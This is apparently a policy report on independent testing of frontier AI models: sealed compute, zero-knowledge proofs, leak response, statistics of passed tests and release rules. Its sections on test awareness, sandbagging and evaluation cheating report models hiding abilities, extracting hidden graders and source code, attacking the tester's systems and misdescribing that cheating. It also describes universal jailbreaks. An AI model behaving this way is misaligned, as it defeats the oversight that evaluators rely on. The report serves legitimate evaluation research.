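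The pilots also used a small model on a single GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes tests of sealed machines running Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters. The largest needed sealed GPUs because ordinary processors couldn't move data fast enough. A frontier model needs many machines working together, which Trask and colleagues list as future work.

Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did, so speed is not the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% extra computing. Song cites measurements in which one of NVIDIA's GPUs lost 2.9% of its throughput when handling 64 requests at once, but 15.4% when handling one at a time.

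A full evaluation is also harder to seal than a list of questions. In a cyberattack test, the model needs tools and a network of target computers, all of which would have to be inside the sealed environment. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its surroundings, the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop. But in their design the machine hashes software as it loads, so it isn't clear that it would detect a later change.

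Sealing the prompts also stops the developer from noticing misuse. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of Heron without safeguards to plan a real attack. Larkfield could cap the number of prompts, and a neutral third party could keep an encrypted record of them and open it only if there were grounds for suspicion. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary of this general kind, though they expect developers to resist giving up control.

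The US government is interested in this approach. On 27 March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on testing AI systems when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential. The research is meant to inform voluntary standards, but the announcement doesn't commit CAISI to using sealed machines to test unreleased models.

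### Could cryptography replace the trusted chip?

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers work on data that none of them can read. Suppose one of Heron's weights is 7. Larkfield splits it into two random-looking numbers, such as 52 and −45, and gives each to a different computer. Neither computer can work out the weight from its own number. The computers can add hidden numbers separately and combine the totals at the end, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, so running one this way takes a great many messages.

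*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) lists several systems that apply this method to language models. One of them, PUMA, took about five minutes per token in 2023 with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, writing 500-token answers to 400 tasks would take almost two years. Newer systems are faster, but nobody has shown that the method is practical for a frontier model.

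A zero-knowledge proof lets Larkfield prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Larkfield publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, then attaches a proof to each answer. This could reveal if Larkfield swapped the model, but it doesn't hide the tasks from Larkfield, which still has to run them.

These proofs are getting cheaper quickly:

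- With a system called zkLLM, proving one run of Llama 2 took 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter version, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Song gives 803 seconds for the 13-billion version.
- FlashProve, a 2026 system from a different team, can handle a model with 400 billion parameters. Song reports that each proof takes about 72 times as long as the model needs to read the text.
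- *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's cost at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token, and FlashProve's at 0.56 per active parameter and token, on newer hardware.

Proving every answer would still take a great deal of computation, but the body could check a random sample. Suppose Larkfield secretly uses a weaker model for 20% of 400 answers. If it has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the body will check, the body would catch it about 99% of the time with 20 proofs. At FlashProve's ratio, those proofs would take about 3.6 times as long as reading all 400 answers once.

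FlashProve proves the result of a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and the real model can give slightly different answers. Song's system checks the real arithmetic, but by default it is guaranteed to catch cheating only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. Its full proofs have also been limited to small models. For now, zero-knowledge proofs could at best supplement a sealed machine or an API test.

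### How much does each level of access expose?

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues defined three levels of access by combining their three depths of access, from black-box to white-box, with the amount of information about the model. They believe these levels match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it could expose | When it might suit |
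|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Prompts and outputs, sometimes without safeguards; basic facts such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures | Dangerous outputs and general facts about the model | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| **AL2** | Word probabilities, some internal states and further training; details of the developer's own tests and filters | The model's size and architecture, and ways around its safeguards | Large jumps in ability |
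| **AL3** | Full view of internal states; full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Training methods, and possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model | Step changes in ability, or when a release depends on the results |

By their reasoning, a body whose findings affect release decisions may need AL3, the level that exposes the most. They think developers can reduce the risk from this exposure by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators inspect the model through a special API.

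The levels describe what the developer reveals, but deeper access can also expose the evaluator's confidential material. If the body trains Heron further on Larkfield's servers, using its own examples of weapons work, Larkfield can see those examples. A sealed machine is therefore more useful at AL2 and AL3, but it would have to limit how much internal data the evaluator can export, because an evaluator with unlimited exports might be able to rebuild the model.

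### People, contracts and public records

Technology can't stop a person from repeating a question they have read. The body can limit the damage by dividing its suite so that hardly anyone sees all of it. Suppose the body splits 400 tasks into eight groups of 50, written and checked by different people, and Larkfield gets hold of one group. If Heron would normally get half the tasks right, and Larkfield trains it to fail all 50 leaked tasks, Heron's overall score drops by only 6.25 points. Its score on the leaked group would be 50 points below its score on the rest, about seven times the standard error for 50 tasks, so the body would easily notice. The body can also split the key to the full suite so that two officials are needed to open the suite.

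The body can help identify a leaker by slightly changing the wording in each person's copy. Ten places with two possible wordings each are enough for 1,024 different copies. But a careful leaker can rephrase the tasks, and two people who compare copies will find the changes. A decoy task with an invented answer, included in only one copy, is harder to remove. If a later model gives that answer, someone probably trained it on that copy.

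Staff with access to both the tasks and the developer's secrets need screening, and those who handle classified tasks need clearance. Charnock and colleagues also recommend confidentiality agreements and written rules for each test. In the US, federal employees who reveal a company's trade secrets without authorisation can already go to prison. A legislature could create a similar offence for the staff of a private body.

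Freedom of information laws can also force a government tester to disclose secrets. The American law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information that outsiders give them, which should cover most of what Larkfield tells a government tester. It doesn't clearly protect unclassified test questions that the agency wrote itself. In Britain, the institute can refuse requests on grounds of national security or commercial harm, but it usually has to weigh the public interest first. The law that creates an evaluation body should expressly exempt test questions, and keep dangerous ones exempt after the body retires them.

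### What should the body do after a leak?

The contract should require both sides to report a suspected leak within a day or two, because a developer that doesn't know about it may train on the tasks by accident. The body should then stop using the affected group of tasks and record when the leak probably happened. Results from models that finished training before that date remain valid. For later models, the body should recalculate the scores without the leaked tasks and tell whoever relied on the old scores. Dropping 50 tasks out of 400 raises the standard error only from 2.5 to about 2.7 points, so the body can usually keep testing while it writes replacements. If it doesn't know how much leaked, it needs a reserve suite it has never used.

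A leaked task that would help someone build a weapon is also a public danger, so the body should warn the government and ask websites to remove the task. The body should avoid confirming publicly which circulating questions are real.

If Heron's weights were stolen, nobody could undo the theft. Larkfield would need to know immediately which version was taken and whether it had safeguards, and officials would need the body's findings on what that version can do. The body should therefore decide in advance who may receive its unpublished results in an emergency, even before the report is finished.

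## What does a passed test show?

A model passes a test of dangerous abilities by failing the tasks. If Heron breaks into a simulated company network even once without cheating, the evaluators know that it can. If it never gets in, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had bad luck, poor tools or too little computing power, or it may have recognised the test and held back. A report on a pass has to address all of these possibilities, some of which are much harder to rule out than others.

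### How much luck can explain

Suppose Heron has the same chance, *p*, of breaking in on every run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit for *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. For 10 failed runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so a model that breaks in a quarter of the time could plausibly pass. The limit falls to about 5% after 60 failed runs and 1% after about 300.

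Whether 5% is low enough depends on how cheaply an attacker can try again. In 20 independent tries, a model with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If a run costs $100 and one in 20 works, a success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 7% to 65%.

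The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts. The apparent improvement could be luck. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The institute has acknowledged in its work on computing budgets that its samples are too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

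Mythos Preview also passed one of the April tests, because it couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT systems on the way there. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

| Model | Simulated network | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval |
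|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

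These intervals cover only the chance variation between repeated runs on one network. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would be very weak evidence of how a model would perform on a network with different software. This problem is worst for long tasks, which matter most but are expensive to build. Only six tasks in AISI's suite of narrower cyber tests would take an expert eight hours or more.

Evaluators also have to check successes. The last two rows of the table come from AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models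 solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

But a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists these and other caveats. The result therefore shows what the Astra models can do when they start partly inside a small network that nobody is watching, which is still alarming. The router error also makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure slightly more informative, since it presumably had the same head start.

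### Tools, effort and computing budget

A model that runs out of tokens halfway through an attack gets the same score as one that cannot make any progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in software, maths, medicine and general expert knowledge to find out how much token limits affect scores. They also used AISI's existing data from two cyber tests.

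The experiment differed from the usual set-up in three ways. Models got 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the typical limit. When a model's working memory filled up, the software replaced older material with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in some runs they were told whether each answer was right.

Scores on several of the tests kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models gained the most. The researchers deliberately used simple methods that weren't tailored to each test, so an attacker who put more work into the tools might do even better.

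AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how a test's token budget can change a safety judgement. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best recent models, that length is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a capability threshold were set at 8 hours, the same models would pass with the smaller budget and fail with the larger one.

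Small token budgets limit models most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs grows with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A body can't raise the budget indefinitely. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so equal gains require ever larger increases in budget. But the body can plot the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten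 a curve.

How much extra computing helps a model may also depend on feedback. Someone attacking a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, so it is realistic to give the model that information in a cyber test. Someone following a model's instructions for a biological weapon may get no useful feedback for weeks. AISI thinks extra computing probably helps less in such fields, and on a medical benchmark every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget.

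The software around the model, called the harness, can make just as much difference. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness summarised earlier work during the attack. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because many users will use the model through it.

The body should therefore demand the developer's best harness and its advice on using it, along with the model's unedited reasoning and enough computing to see where the curve flattens. For every result it should record:

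- the exact checkpoint, its reasoning setting, and which safeguards were on;
- the harness and tools, and whether the model received feedback;
- the number of runs and the limits on tokens, steps and time;
- how the score changed with the budget, and what each success cost;
- how many runs ended in a refusal, a technical fault or cheating.

Without this record, a second team can't tell whether a different result came from a better model or a better set-up.

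### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert behaviour became more common when the researchers removed this awareness and rarer when they added it. So the models had probably improved less than the drop to 0.4% suggests.

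Some later models show stronger signs of awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Anthropic found remarks showing this awareness in about 13% of transcripts from its automated audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the system card, or safety report, it published with the model in autumn 2025. Apollo found a rate of 52% for GPT-5.5 when the model had a reason to do badly, compared with 0% in samples without that reason.

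These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. They also include only cases in which the model's output states that it may be in a test, so a model that recognises a test without mentioning it would count as unaware.

Keeping tasks secret prevents a model from memorising them, but the model may still recognise that a task is a test. Clues include a fictional company with no real customers, a tidy set of instructions, a hidden string of text to find, and the computer the test runs on. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running it. The agent still identified AISI and its human operator, and reconstructed part of AISI's research history.

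An evaluation body can make its tests harder to recognise by removing its name from its systems, building tasks from records of real work, and adding the clutter that real networks have. It can also check how well a model distinguishes test transcripts from real ones. If the model does this easily, the body should put less trust in tests of how the model behaves, such as whether it deceives its users. Tests of what a model can do are less affected, because recognising a test doesn't help with a hard task, but they are still less reliable if the model has some reason to fail.

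Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is hard to detect from answers alone because a model that hides an ability can look just like a weaker one. AISI organised an exercise in which one team built sandbagging models and another tried ten ways of detecting them. The second team couldn't reliably tell them from models that weren't sandbagging. A little extra training on correct answers brought out a sandbagging model's hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too.

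In a capability test, the body mainly needs to know what the model can do, so it can leave open whether the model was hiding that ability. This is a strong reason to insist on access that allows further training.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. When their software detected an official emissions test, it ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

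Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests for years. Then a research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid a small team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary American roads. The group expected the American cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The team drove three cars around California with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a laboratory.

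The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and kept asking questions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

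The evidence came from measurements in normal use, and repeating the official test would never have produced it. The confession came because a regulator could withhold approval. An evaluation body should therefore compare a model's test results with its behaviour in real work, starting with the developer's internal deployment.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. But an AI model might learn to behave better under test without anyone at the developer intending it or knowing about it.

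### Three scores for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated so often that METR got three very different estimates.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed part of a secret set of checks. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same kind of harness.

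| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its normal rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Each method has a fault. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

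The suite also had only five tasks, out of 228, that would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The judgment seems reasonable, but it isn't the same as the model passing the test, and the most useful of those scores came from OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, and said the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

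Other models cheat too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some cyber tests. When a set-up error made one test impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Because a model's own account is unreliable, AISI combines manual review with monitoring software. In a cyber test, evaluators should also ask whether the cheating itself demonstrated the skill they were trying to measure.

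METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since OpenAI had caught the behaviour and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. A test that finds unusually little misbehaviour could therefore be a reason to investigate further.

### What to write after a pass

Suppose that Heron never manages to take over a simulated network. The body could responsibly write something like this:

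> Evaluators ran Heron's 3 March checkpoint 60 times, without safeguards, against one simulated company network that had no human defenders. Heron never took control of the network. If these runs are typical, its success rate there is probably below 5%. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Heron was still making slightly more progress at the highest token budgets, so an attacker with more money or better tools might succeed. In nine runs, Heron's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. The evaluators found no sign that it held back, but they can't rule this out. They didn't test how much Heron would help a human attacker.

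The report shouldn't say that Heron is safe or that it can't carry out cyberattacks. Those claims need a longer argument that the tasks cover the main ways of causing harm, that the evaluators tried hard enough, and that Heron didn't deliberately underperform. In 2024 AISI published a template for such an "inability" argument for cyberattacks. The report should also say which changes to Heron would make the pass expire, such as a much longer memory or further training by customers.

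Comparing a model with others can make a pass more convincing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may treat a model as acceptably safe if it is broadly weaker than one they have already judged safe. A surprising failure on cyber tasks is easier to believe if the model is also mediocre at programming. If Heron is excellent at programming but fails at closely related attacks, the evaluators should suspect that the test is flawed or that Heron is performing below its ability.

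Training records can help the evaluators find out why Heron passed. If earlier checkpoints did well on a dangerous skill and the final one does badly, Larkfield may have removed the knowledge or taught Heron to refuse, and the evaluators need to know which. The records can also show whether training rewarded Heron for deceiving its graders. Developers won't want to publish this material, but Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could read it and report only the conclusion.

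Evaluators with access to Heron's internal states can also look for signs that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, and can try to suppress that recognition to see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this access because a deceptive model could look harmless in tests and act differently after release. The methods are still unreliable, so a clean result should add only a little confidence.

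Records of real use come closest to the road tests that caught Volkswagen. Records from Larkfield's internal deployment could show Heron doing things it failed to do in tests, or breaking rules it followed when it suspected an evaluation. Larkfield can then release Heron to a small group of customers first and give the body summaries of attempted misuse. Attackers will try to hide what they are doing, and the first warning of a biological weapon may come too late. But if real use reveals an ability that the tests missed, the body should withdraw the pass and recheck other models that passed the same tests.

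## How could the findings decide whether a model is released?

Larkfield can ignore the evaluation body's report on Heron unless a law or contract gives the report some force. The table lists seven possible arrangements, from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who decides on release | What law it needs | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidential advice** | The developer | None | Ignore the advice, since no outsider will know |
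| **Published opinion** | The developer | None, if a contract protects the right to publish | Hand over the model too late for a report before launch |
| **Duty to answer** | The developer, after replying in public | A duty to reply by a deadline | Send a vague reply |
| **Automatic safeguards** | The developer, once the required safeguards work | A law that sets thresholds and safeguards, or makes developers follow their own | Train the model to score just below the threshold |
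| **Staged release** | The developer at first, then a regulator at each wider stage | A power to limit who gets access | Call thousands of customers "trusted partners" |
| **Temporary hold** | The developer, unless a regulator or court steps in before time runs out | A duty to notify the regulator and wait | Present a new model as an update to an old one |
| **Licence** | A regulator | A ban on unlicensed release | Launch abroad, or keep the model in-house and sell the work it does |

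Most government testing in Britain and the US belongs in the first two rows, and testers can easily lose even the right to publish. Days after President Trump signed his June order on cyber tests, officials reportedly told CAISI, the US testing office, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

The duty to answer has a precedent in American transport. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must say in writing within 90 days whether it will follow the recommendation, and give reasons if it won't. Under a similar rule, Larkfield could still launch Heron against the body's advice, but someone there would have to sign a public explanation, which could count heavily against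 Larkfield in court after an accident.

California's SB 53 already gives automatic safeguards some legal backing by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But a developer can rewrite its framework, and Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is about the law's implementation.

A hold and a licence differ mainly in what happens if the regulator does nothing. When a hold runs out, the developer can release the model. Large American mergers work this way. The companies notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal have to go to court. Under a licence, the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, as with a new drug. An understaffed regulator would therefore let too many models through under a hold and approve too few under a licence.

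### How to write the criterion

The criterion has to specify in advance which ability matters and what level of it is too high. A law that simply banned "dangerous" models would let officials decide what the word meant after seeing whose model it was.

Developers' thresholds are a useful start, but they describe harms more than measurements. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy says Anthropic can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show whether a model has crossed a threshold.

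Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other conditions, progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, but this doesn't establish whether the threshold was met, because the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.

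For Heron, a testable criterion might read:

> If a model takes control of the reference network in more than 10% of runs when tested without safeguards and with 100 million tokens per run, its developer may not release it. The exception is if ten experts each spend 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in the version the developer plans to sell, and none of them finds one.

A universal jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The 10% figure includes a safety margin because attackers may get more out of Heron than the evaluators did. If officials think the real danger starts at 20%, they should set the limit below that.

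The safeguards can have a margin too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. Someone who finds a small gap in the filters then tends to reach only the harmless material. However, the model also refuses more legitimate work.

The criterion also needs a way to judge jailbreaks that aren't universal. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The comparison with existing tools is sensible, but if a release rule lets each developer match what is already on the market, the acceptable level of danger rises with every launch. A regulator should instead compare models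 with a fixed baseline and change that baseline only deliberately.

Inconclusive results will be common. Suppose the body runs Heron 60 times. It can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below the 10% limit only if Heron succeeds no more than once, and 95% confident that the rate is above the limit only if Heron succeeds at least 11 times. Any result from 2 to 10 successes is inconclusive. A model with a true rate of 5%, half the limit, would get a clear pass only about 19% of the time. With 300 runs, it would get one more than 90% of the time.

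The criterion should therefore specify who pays for extra runs and what happens in the meantime. A June policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would let a government agency act if an evaluator didn't have enough time or access. This is a good rule because a developer could otherwise benefit from handing over its model late. If the body caused the problem, through a broken task or too few staff, the developer should be able to launch at the deadline with the stronger safeguards in place.

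### What the developers' own rules say

None of the three leading developers gives an outside evaluator a veto. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, assesses the remaining risk and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether to deploy.

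Outside findings serve as evidence in this process. OpenAI describes a case in which external assessors reviewed its methods and pointed out gaps that mattered to the decision, and the company then addressed them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework itself.

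Anthropic gives outsiders a more formal role. For models that cross its threshold for automated research, it plans to have at least one disinterested outside party review its risk reports. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but an unfavorable review still doesn't stop a launch.

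The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning tests. If a model reaches a critical level, a governance body inside the company decides whether the safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) justifies release. Google also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which says in a report that outside assessment can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. The Forum does suggest that outsiders rerun tests whose results fall close to a threshold, where a second opinion is most likely to change a decision.

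### When should a bad result stop a launch?

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models exceed a danger threshold. A test flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. A flagged model then has a 47% chance (80/170) of exceeding the threshold, and a model that passes has a 2.4% chance (20/830).

So slightly more than half of the flagged models are below the threshold, which makes a flag a weak basis for a permanent ban but a good reason to test again. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, a model that fails both has an 88% chance of exceeding the threshold. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because a model that hides an ability from one team may also hide it from the next.

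If poor elicitation means the test catches only 40% of the 100 dangerous models, it misses 60. Those 60 then make up 6.9% of the 870 models that pass.

Whether 2.4% or 6.9% is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose that a month's hold costs $200 million, that releasing a model above the threshold causes $5 billion of harm on average, and that the developer can fix the problem during the hold. These figures are invented. A hold is worthwhile if the probability of danger times the harm exceeds the cost of delay, which here means a probability above 4%. The average cost per model under three simple rules is:

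| Rule | Test catches 80% | Test catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model at once | $500 million | $500 million |
| Hold only flagged models | $134 million | $326 million |
| Hold every model for a month | $200 million | $200 million |

The regulator should trust a pass on the better test, but if it has only the worse one, it should hold every model, because even a model that passes is above the 4% line. Developers with safe models therefore also benefit from improving the test, since they would otherwise have to wait.

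If the average harm were $50 billion, the threshold would drop to 0.4%, and the test would have to catch about 97% of dangerous models before a pass could justify immediate release. Few people would claim that any current test catches that many.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters who decides. Suppose that Larkfield bears the whole cost of a delay but would pay for only 5% of the harm, or $250 million, because the victims can't recover the rest. It would then hold Heron only if the probability of danger were above 80%. Larkfield would therefore launch a flagged model even if it fully accepted the 47% probability that the model is dangerous.

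### Three launches in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. AISI's experts had tested its safeguards and, in six hours, found a universal jailbreak that gave access to the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI couldn't verify the final version, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out. The test apparently improved the safeguards, but OpenAI had no duty to wait for a retest. A criterion like the one for Heron would have required a retest, because it applies to the version the developer plans to sell.

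On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

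Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including people in the US and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said it followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same code.

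The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggested that the Commerce Department had used its power to require an export licence by private notice to a company, as it has done with chip sales to China. HEAL Security reported that the letter cited powers over emerging technologies and over exports that foreign military intelligence might use. Congress evidently didn't design either power to regulate a chatbot's safeguards.

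On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the tests don't explain why the government needed the ban. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer couldn't test its model against that standard.

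OpenAI's Astra is the best example of a staged release. OpenAI announced on 1 September that the model had met the company's Critical threshold, and two days later released it to a limited number of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. AISI and the US government had early access, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged that Astra had met it and chose the safeguards.

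The public learned some of AISI's findings, such as the Zero Energy results of 1 December, only much later. Nothing public indicates that the wider release depended on AISI's results. A staged release protects people only if someone can stop the next stage when evidence from the previous one shows a problem.

| Launch | What outsiders found | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** (April) | AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours | OpenAI changed the safeguards and launched without AISI's confirmation |
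| **Fable 5 and Mythos 5** (June) | Testers found no universal jailbreak before launch; Amazon found a narrow one | The government forced a suspension after launch and lifted it on 30 June |
| **Astra** (September) | AISI and the US government tested it; AISI reported strong cyber results later | OpenAI staged the release under its own rules |

### What a release gate misses

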